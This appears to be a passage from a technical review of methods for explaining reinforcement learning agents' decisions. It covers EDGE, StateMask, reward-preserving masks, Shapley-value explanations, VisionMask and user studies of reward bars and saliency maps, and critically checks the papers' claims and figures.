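Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy. This is fair for the average forecast, but a probability that is off by 0.44 can reverse an explanation. Most of the worst errors are in forecasts for actions that the policy didn't choose, and comparisons between actions depend on those forecasts. The errors also arose under favourable conditions, since the explainers trained for 5 million steps, ten times as long as the policy, in a game small enough to store in a table.

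The method also leaves out everything beyond its horizon, whereas Temporal Reward Decomposition includes the remainder in its last entry. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the missing part can be as large as γᴴ / (1 − γ), where H is the horizon. With a γ of 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, this is about 74 out of a maximum of 100. Little was missing here because the taxi usually finishes within 30 steps. In a longer task, the user would need some other way to tell that an important reward comes after the chart ends.

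### Which steps decided the game?

Forecasts explain a decision that the user has already picked out. After losing a game with several hundred decisions, a developer first needs to know which ones to examine. EDGE, by Guo and colleagues, searches recorded episodes for the steps that best account for the final reward. It needs only the states, actions and rewards, not the agent's network.

1. Record many episodes and the final reward of each. For Pong, Guo and colleagues used 21,500 training episodes, padded to 200 steps each.
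2. Train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to produce a summary of each step and a summary of the whole episode.
3. Feed the summaries into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs. It assigns each step t a value fₜ with two parts. One part is similar for similar steps, and the other is similar for steps from similar episodes.
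4. Predict the final reward y as a weighted sum of these values: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise. For games that end in a win or a loss, the sums become probabilities of the two results.
5. Present the steps with the largest weights as the most important.

The model measures similarity with a kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀΘ(x − x′)). The kernel is 1 for identical summaries and approaches 0 as they grow apart. The learned matrix Θ determines which differences count. Comparing all 4.3 million steps of the Pong data with one another would be far too slow, so EDGE compares them with 100 learned reference points.

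The weights in step 4 are the same for all episodes. If time step 50 has a large weight, it counts as important in every game of Pong, wherever the ball is. Guo and colleagues suggest two remedies. The user can look for time steps in an episode that are similar, according to the model, to the globally important ones, or a small network can calculate new weights for each episode. The version with new weights had slightly lower fidelity in their tests.

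EDGE predicted the winner of unseen episodes with at least 99.2 per cent accuracy in Pong and two games with simulated robots. But a step can predict a result without having determined it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss perfectly, but a developer would also want to know which earlier move left the paddle out of position. RUDDER has the same difficulty when the last state alone predicts the return.

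EDGE also needs episodes with different outcomes. The far-sighted agent in the corridor always goes right and always gets 10 points, so a model could predict its final reward without using information from any step. EDGE therefore couldn't identify the first move as important.

### Steps where any action would do

StateMask, by Cheng and colleagues, finds out what matters by interfering with the agent. A second network, the mask, looks at each state and decides whether the agent may act as usual or has to take a random different action. Training looks for a mask that leaves the agent's average return unchanged:

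minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

Here η is the expected return from the start of an episode. If the agent can act at random in a state without reducing its return, its choice there is unimportant. The less likely the trained mask is to randomize the agent's action in a state, the more important that state is. In the corridor, a random first move would send the far-sighted agent to the coin and reduce its return, so the mask would learn not to randomize that step.

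The absolute value makes training awkward. A simple program would raise the masked agent's return whenever it is too low and lower it whenever it is too high, and could swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for updates that satisfy

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original agent) − η(old mask)

Suppose the original agent's return is 0.9 and the masked agent's is 0.6. The next mask is allowed to produce any return from 0.6 to 1.2, so the gap between the two agents' returns can't exceed 0.3. The algorithm enforces these limits only approximately, but the gap shrank steadily during training in all ten games.

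A mask that never interferes also leaves the return unchanged, but it explains nothing. To rule it out, the objective includes a bonus for interfering often. However, Cheng and colleagues set the weight of this bonus to 0 in five of the ten games. In those games, a mask that never interfered would have satisfied the objective perfectly, and the objective did not reward interfering where random actions do no harm. Cheng and colleagues varied the weight in Pong and in the robot game You-Shall-Not-Pass and found that this made little difference to the quality of the explanations.

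The table shows how far the masked agent's average return differed from the original's, as a percentage of the original.

| Game | The agent's task | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 0.00% |
| StarCraft II | Build an army and destroy the enemy base | 0.40% |
| Pong | Return the ball | 0.89% |
| Connect 4 | Get four pieces in a row | 2.09% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | Run past a blocking robot | 2.58% |
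| Pendulum | Swing a pendulum upright | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Get three marks in a row | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend | Score a penalty against a robot goalkeeper | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough | Move a piece to the opponent's home row | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu | Get rid of all cards before two opponents | 14.98% |

The mean difference is 5.17 per cent. The differences are small enough to show that the masks mostly avoided harmful interference, but a small difference means little unless the mask also interfered often. CartPole, with a difference of 0.00 per cent, is one of the five games without the bonus.

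The importance of individual steps is therefore more informative. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, StateMask marked the first steps, in which the agent produced workers and constructed buildings, and rated the final attack as unimportant. By then the enemy's army was gone, and the agent's units would have destroyed the base even without further orders. The agent is rewarded only when it wins, so a reward map would have highlighted the end of the game. In Kick-And-Defend, StateMask marked the kick but not the ball's flight, when the agent can no longer affect the result.

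### Testing the chosen steps

Guo and colleagues proposed a test of whether the marked steps really matter, and Cheng and colleagues adopted it:

1. Take the most important steps of an episode, for example the top 10 per cent, and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
2. Replay the episode up to the start of this run.
3. Make the agent act at random for l steps.
4. Let it finish the game by itself, and record the change d in the final reward.

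The fidelity score rewards a large change from a short run. In the form that Cheng and colleagues use, where higher is better, it is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change and L is the length of the episode. Suppose random actions during a tenth of the episode change the reward by half of the maximum. The score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.61. If it takes four tenths of the episode to change the reward by 80 per cent of the maximum, the score is only 0.69.

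Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with RUDDER, two other self-explaining networks and saliency methods for a network that predicts the final reward. EDGE had the best fidelity in all settings of the three games that end in a win or a loss, and in most settings of CartPole and Pendulum, which give a reward at every step. Guo and colleagues write that EDGE also predicted the total reward most accurately in CartPole and Pendulum, but in their table, three of the four alternatives have smaller errors in Pendulum.

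Cheng and colleagues ran the test on 500 episodes per game and repeated it three times. StateMask scored highest in all ten games, ahead of EDGE and two methods based on value functions. It beat EDGE most clearly in StarCraft II and DouDizhu, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to EDGE's difficulties with long episodes. StateMask also scored highest for half-trained or weaker agents in four games.

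The corridor shows why value functions can be poor guides here. One of the two methods selects the states with the highest value. The value rises from 5.90 at the start to 10 at the door, so this method would select the last step, where the agent has nothing left to decide. The other method, LazyMDP, measures how much better the best action is than the average one. This gap is 5.90 − (5.90 + 1) / 2 = 2.45 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so LazyMDP would correctly select the first step. In large games, however, LazyMDP depends on accurate action values, which many agents don't supply.

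The fidelity test suits StateMask because both replace the agent's actions with random ones. A good score confirms that the mask learned what it was trained for, but not that random actions are the best measure of importance. If only one of the 165 actions in StarCraft II would lose the game, random selection would pick it less than 1 per cent of the time, and both the mask and the test would classify the step as harmless. The test also uses only the longest unbroken run, so it can miss important steps that are far apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several runs.

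A more practical check is to use the explanation to repair the agent. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games, tried random actions at the steps the explanation marked, and stored the actions that led to a win in a table for the agent to consult. With EDGE's steps, the winning rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. RUDDER's steps raised it by 1.89 points in Pong, and the difference from EDGE was not statistically significant. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure in the two robot games, EDGE's steps did not improve the winning rate. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, StateMask's steps raised it by 0.25 points, and the steps with the highest state values raised it by 0.75.

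Cheng and colleagues then continued the agent's training from the marked steps instead of using a table. With StateMask's steps, the winning rate rose by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 2.40 in Connect 4, more than with any other method's steps. It rose by only 0.47 points in DouDizhu. Training from the marked steps evidently helps, although the gains are modest.

### What 41 viewers preferred

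Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend in which StateMask and the three competing methods had highlighted the critical steps. The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. When the agent was nearly optimal, 71 per cent chose StateMask, compared with 59 per cent when it was weaker. Random answers would have given each method about 25 per cent.

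Cheng and colleagues go beyond this clear preference and conclude that StateMask helps people understand an agent's policy better, but the study didn't ask participants to predict the agent's behaviour or find its mistakes. An explanation can match a viewer's intuition about penalty kicks and still be wrong about this agent. The researchers also recruited people who were easy to reach, and 29 per cent of the participants were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it.

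Cheng and colleagues name several limits of StateMask. It needs a simulator in the many real settings where making an agent act at random is too dangerous. It can also miss steps whose effects cancel. Suppose a random action would lower the agent's return by 1 point at one step and, because the agent usually errs there, raise it by 1 point at another. A mask that randomizes the action at both steps leaves the return unchanged, so both look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues also concede that a list of important states may not be the best thing to show people, and they want to turn such lists into strategies that a person can follow.

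### A moment is not a region

EDGE and StateMask give each step of an episode a single number. They can point a developer to the frame where the kicker strikes the ball, but they don't show whether the ball, the goalkeeper or the kicker's own leg determined the choice. In the corridor, StateMask would mark the first step for both the far-sighted and the short-sighted agent, because a random move would change the return of either. The explanation would be the same for both agents, even though they go in opposite directions for different reasons.

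A developer could use StateMask to find the critical step, Temporal Reward Decomposition to forecast the rewards after each available action, and a saliency map of the largest forecast to look for the region that influenced it. For the far-sighted agent, these methods could identify the first step as critical, forecast the 10 points at the door, and highlight the key. The connection between the forecast and the region is the least certain, as the Breakout frame with the unexplained reversal shows.

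## How have these explanations been tested, and what did the tests find?

Researchers have evaluated these explanations with faithfulness tests, which check whether the marked regions matter to the agent, and user studies, which check whether the explanations help people. An explanation can do well on only one of these. For example, the Seaquest reward map that marked the score display may have been faithful to the reward model but would not have helped a player.

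### What has to stay the same?

A common test of faithfulness hides everything outside the marked regions and checks what changes. The result depends on what the tester compares. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction and distance to the destination. The car follows the direction. The routes to the left and right are equally long, so an observer forecasting the length of the trip would use the distance rather than the direction.

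Suppose the car loses 1 point for every mile it drives. Hiding either part of the sign then has these effects:

| Hidden part | Action | Forecast of the return | Instant reward | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | May change | Same | Same | Same |
| Distance | Same | Changes | Same | Same |

Whether a map is faithful depends on which quantity the tester requires it to preserve. To preserve the action, the map must keep the sign's direction visible, while preserving the forecast requires the distance. If only the reward or the return has to stay the same, the map can hide the whole sign.

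### Masks that preserve the reward

Yang and colleagues, who argue against explanations that reproduce the agent's exact action, built a method that preserves the reward instead:

1. A network looks at the frame s and produces a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. The trained agent chooses one action from the full frame and another from the masked frame, m · s.
3. The environment returns the reward for each action in the same situation.
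4. Training adjusts the mask network to minimise

(R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m · s)))² + α Σᵢ mᵢ

Here π is the agent's fixed policy and R is the environment's reward. The second term keeps the mask small. When Yang and colleagues set α to 0 in the Atari game AirRaid, the mask marked almost the whole picture. Gradients cannot pass through the game from the reward back to the action, so the mask network learns by reinforcement learning, in single-step episodes.

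The reward masks in *Causal State Distillation* hide parts of the picture from a network that predicts the reward. Yang and colleagues instead hide parts of the picture from the policy, so their masks show what the agent has to see to earn the same reward, but not how much of the reward each region accounts for.

Yang and colleagues tested the masks by having agents play whole Atari games while seeing only the marked pixels. The table gives the average returns over five random seeds.

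| Game | Masks that preserve the reward | Masks that preserve the action | Blurring | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

This is a harder test than the one the reward masks were trained for, because mistakes add up over a game. Both kinds of learned mask did much better than blurring and gradients, but they performed similarly to each other, except perhaps in Seaquest. The comparison omits the returns of agents that see the full image, so it doesn't show how much the masks reduce performance.

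The two kinds of mask differed more in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards the agent for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane, and penalizes it for obstacles and for leaving the road. The action masks marked all three lines on the road, the white ones at the edges and the yellow one in the middle. The reward masks mostly marked only the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time and had the agent drive with 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line had little effect on performance, removing the left line made it slightly worse, and removing the right line sharply reduced the agent's return.

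This is good evidence that the agent needs the right line and can earn its usual reward without the yellow one. Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line redundant and even fake. But in another of their tests, the masked agent's steering matched the original less closely when the yellow line was missing, and more closely when the road had two extra yellow lines. The yellow line seems to affect the exact steering, so a map of what affects the steering should include it.

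They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that action masks still marked the line. They take this as proof that the line does not affect the agent's decisions. However, a network that has never seen a yellow line has not learned to ignore one, and may well react to it. Comparing the retrained agent's steering with and without the line would have shown whether it does.

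A further experiment supports their main point. Yang and colleagues trained masks to preserve the action, using the same trial-and-error procedure as for the reward masks, and the yellow line reappeared. So the difference between the maps comes from the choice of what to preserve, not from the training procedure. They concede that action masks help users predict what an agent will do, and describe the features in reward masks as more like a "safety boundary".

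### When an empty mask passes

Preserving the instant reward is a weak requirement when rewards are rare. Yang and colleagues found a non-zero reward at 1.36 per cent of steps in Pong, 3.59 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.37 per cent in Breakout. When every action at a step earns 0, an empty mask preserves the reward perfectly, and the penalty on mask size favours it.

Yang and colleagues still obtained sensible masks in these games, and they present this as evidence that the method can handle rare rewards. The network's design probably helps. It reuses the part of the agent that processes images, and it draws the masks for all frames, so what it learns from frames with a reward can carry over to frames without one.

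In the corridor with the coin and the key, a reward mask can keep the key visible even though moving right earns nothing, which the recipe can't do. Suppose the far-sighted agent goes right if it sees the key and left if it doesn't. Hiding the key would then change the instant reward from 0 to 1, so the mask can't hide it. This works only because the coin is one step away. If the coin were two steps away, both first moves would earn 0 and the mask could hide the key.

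A version of the method that compares the discounted rewards of K steps avoids this problem if K is large enough. The agent chooses its first action from the masked frame and the rest from full frames. In the corridor, K = 6 would include the 10 points at the door, so the mask would have to show the key again. In Duckietown, masks made with K = 10 marked the same lines as before, but further ahead.

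### What a feature contributes to the result

Shapley values measure how much each part of an observation contributes, rather than selecting which parts to keep. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) examined how earlier researchers had applied them to agents. They found that applying Shapley values to the policy explains the agent's choice of action, and applying them to the value function explains a forecast of future reward, but neither explains how much a feature helps the agent perform.

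The first example is a small grid with two columns, where the best move is always north. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal row earns an extra 10. The value of going north is 8 from the two squares in the bottom row and 9 from the two squares above. If the position is unknown, the predicted value is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects 8 points whether or not it observes its row, so the row contributes nothing to its performance.

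The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the value function predicts 0 in every position and every square has a Shapley value of 0. Even the two squares with which the opponent threatens to win get 0, although a player who couldn't see them might fail to block.

Beechey and colleagues therefore remove features from the agent's view and measure what happens to its return. First they need to know how the agent would act in state s if it saw only the features in a set C:

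π_C(a | s) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

The policy π_C averages the agent's choices over all states s′ that match s in the visible features s_C, weighted by how often the agent visits them. The value of the set C is the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s and its usual policy everywhere else. Seeing all the features instead of none changes the expected return, and Shapley's formula divides that change among the features.

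With this definition, information can be harmful. In a taxi game, the agent has to fetch a passenger before driving to the destination. Knowing the destination contributes negatively before the pickup, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive straight to the destination. In a Minesweeper position, one square contributed far more than the others. Beechey and colleagues inspected the position and found that only this square revealed the exact location of the second mine.

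Beechey and colleagues' 2025 paper sorts these cases into three targets: behaviour, predictions and outcomes. It names the instant reward as a possible outcome but focuses on the expected return. Its definition would cover the instant reward if the discount factor were 0. In the corridor, hiding the key from the far-sighted agent lowers its return from 5.90 to 1, so the key contributes 4.90 to the return. But hiding the key also raises the instant reward from 0 to 1, so the key contributes −1 to the instant reward. That second figure is correct, but it would give the user a very poor explanation of why the agent went right.

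These explanations also depend on how the agent would act with part of its view hidden. Suppose two cars turn right at the junction when they see the whole sign. The first follows the direction, and guesses if the direction is hidden. The second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance of 10 miles. For the first car, the direction contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right and the distance contributes 0. For the second, each contributes 0.25. The cars behave identically when nothing is hidden, so watching them in normal traffic would not show which explanation is right.

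The 2023 experiments use small games in which the researchers could calculate every value exactly. *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, the paper on VisionMask, objects that the method requires knowledge of how the environment works, which is unrealistic. To reduce computation, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains networks to estimate the Shapley values, so that a user doesn't have to calculate them afresh for every state.

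### Testing the map by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and impossible to refute. They propose treating each explanation as a hypothesis about the game and testing it with counterfactuals, asking what the agent would do if the game were different. If an agent fires because of a shark, removing the shark should change what it does. They examined three types of saliency map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. The lane experiments in Duckietown and the re-rendered drawers in *CriticHack* test maps in a similar way.

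VisionMask reports three examples of removing an object that its map marked in a game frame. In Mario, the agent jumped right instead of moving left when a biting plant was removed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent accelerated when the car ahead was removed, and in Seaquest it stopped firing when a shark was removed. These individual cases are convincing, but three examples don't show how often the marked objects matter.

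The larger evaluation measures whether the agent chooses the same action when it sees only the pixels a map marks. VisionMask draws a separate mask for each available action. It is trained to make the agent repeat its chosen action when shown only the pixels marked for that action, and have no preference among actions when shown only the unmarked pixels. A penalty keeps the masks small. The table compares VisionMask with five other methods in Super Mario Bros., with all figures given as percentages.

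| Method | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 98.3 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| Blurring | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 | 63.3 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 | 65.5 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 | 81.2 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 82.3 |

The insertion test adds the marked pixels one at a time, most important first, and measures how quickly the agent becomes likely to choose its original action, so higher scores are better. The deletion test removes the pixels in the same order, and lower scores are better. Sparseness is high if a map concentrates on a few pixels. Across six games and simulators, VisionMask had the best score in 17 of 18 comparisons of accuracy, insertion and deletion. It preserved the action in 87.8 per cent of cases in the shooter VizDoom and in at least 95.9 per cent in each of the other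 five.

The comparison with blurring is a little unfair, because VisionMask is trained for exactly what the accuracy test measures, while blurring only estimates the effect of one spot at a time. Explainer is a better comparison because it also learns masks, and its accuracy in MsPacman was within about 1 percentage point of VisionMask's. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge an explanation. RISE preserved the action in 80.5 per cent of cases, but its map was spread almost evenly over the screen and so explained almost nothing.

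The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In a separate test on Mario, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 when the researchers replaced them with the game's background and 51.7 when they used black. None of the measures involves reward, so a map can preserve the action every time without showing whether Mario moved left for safety or for points.

### Do people like the maps, or understand the agent?

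VisionMask also showed 63 people nine decisions with the corresponding maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. More than 89 per cent said yes. Like the StateMask study, this measures what people think of an explanation, not whether they can predict the agent.

In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues tried to bring explanations closer to how people see a game by using human-labelled examples to train agents to link parts of the picture to concepts such as "dinosaur" or "slime". In their user study, these explanations matched human judgement better than those of other methods, and participants preferred them. Because the agents were trained to match human labels, these results are not independent evidence that the explanations are faithful. Ji and colleagues instead argue that they are faithful because the network computes its action from the same concept scores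 that it displays.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a more demanding study. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the target. They then saw what the agent did, along with one of four displays:

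- no explanation, only the action, its effect on the game and the score
- saliency maps
- bars with the component action values for six types of reward
- both the maps and the bars

At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of facts about the agent.

Participants who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005), but participants who saw only one display did not score significantly higher. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

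The descriptions show what people learned from each display. Of the 13 participants who wrote that the agent considered its future score, 9 had seen the bars. Eight noticed that the agent expected large penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. These expectations came from drSARSA's flaw, since its values included the agent's random attacks on friends during training. Saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 who wrote this, 10 had seen the maps.

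Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. In three of the 14 decisions, participants with both displays were the least accurate and those with no explanation were the most accurate. In another, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, apparently because they underestimated how heavily the agent weighted its own health. Seeing both displays also added more time than the sum of what maps alone and bars alone added. Participants with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

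The bars showed long-run values with a discount factor of 0.9, which the researchers described to participants as predictions of future score. The saliency maps explained the same values. Every group could also see the instant reward, but only as a number. After the first decision, for example, the score rose by 121 points, 21 for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. The group without explanations therefore knew what each action had earned, but still described the agent less well than the group with both the bars and the saliency maps. The study did not test an instant-reward map, because nothing linked the points to regions of the picture.

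### Reward bars and clips of behaviour

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so a user also needs a good selection of decisions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out situations where the choice of action greatly affects the expected return. The study compared four displays. Two showed videos of either HIGHLIGHTS situations or randomly sampled ones, and the other two showed still images of the same kinds of situation with reward bars.

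Participants recruited online had to work out the agents' priorities, such as whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Pacman study.

In both studies, people who saw the bars identified significantly more priorities than people who saw either kind of video, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS videos were better than random ones only in Pacman, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall. Adding it may have helped when priorities were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw the bars with HIGHLIGHTS were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent of the time for people who saw the bars with random situations. Given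 the uncertainty in both figures, this difference could be due to chance.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the task favored the bars. As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, it is easy to tell which reward an agent values more from a chart of how much of each reward it expects. In Pacman, they also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' component action values, which are the numbers the bars show.

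Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, whose bars can include rewards that the agent will never collect, like the gold in Cliffworld. Their claim that the bars' values reflect the agent's true policy is correct only in the sense that the agent acts on the sum of those values. Participants could therefore identify an agent's priorities from bars that wrongly predicted the rewards it would collect.

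The ratings support the doubt that asking people whether an explanation helped is a good way to test it. In Pacman, the groups with bars and the group with HIGHLIGHTS videos gave almost the same average ratings, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although the groups with bars answered far more questions correctly.

The Pacman agents also show that instant reward can badly misrepresent an agent's priorities. One agent trained on unweighted rewards of 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still prioritized normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. If it ate a ghost and a normal pill in the same step, a map of the instant reward would assign the ghost at least 20 times as much reward as the pill.

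None of these user studies showed participants a map of the instant reward. Anderson and colleagues and Septon and colleagues showed long-run values, VisionMask's maps explain the choice of action, and StateMask's viewers saw critical steps. Yang and colleagues tested their reward masks on agents but not on people. A useful study would ask participants to predict the next move of an agent that gives up points now to earn more later. It would compare their predictions when they see instant-reward maps with their predictions when they see component action values.
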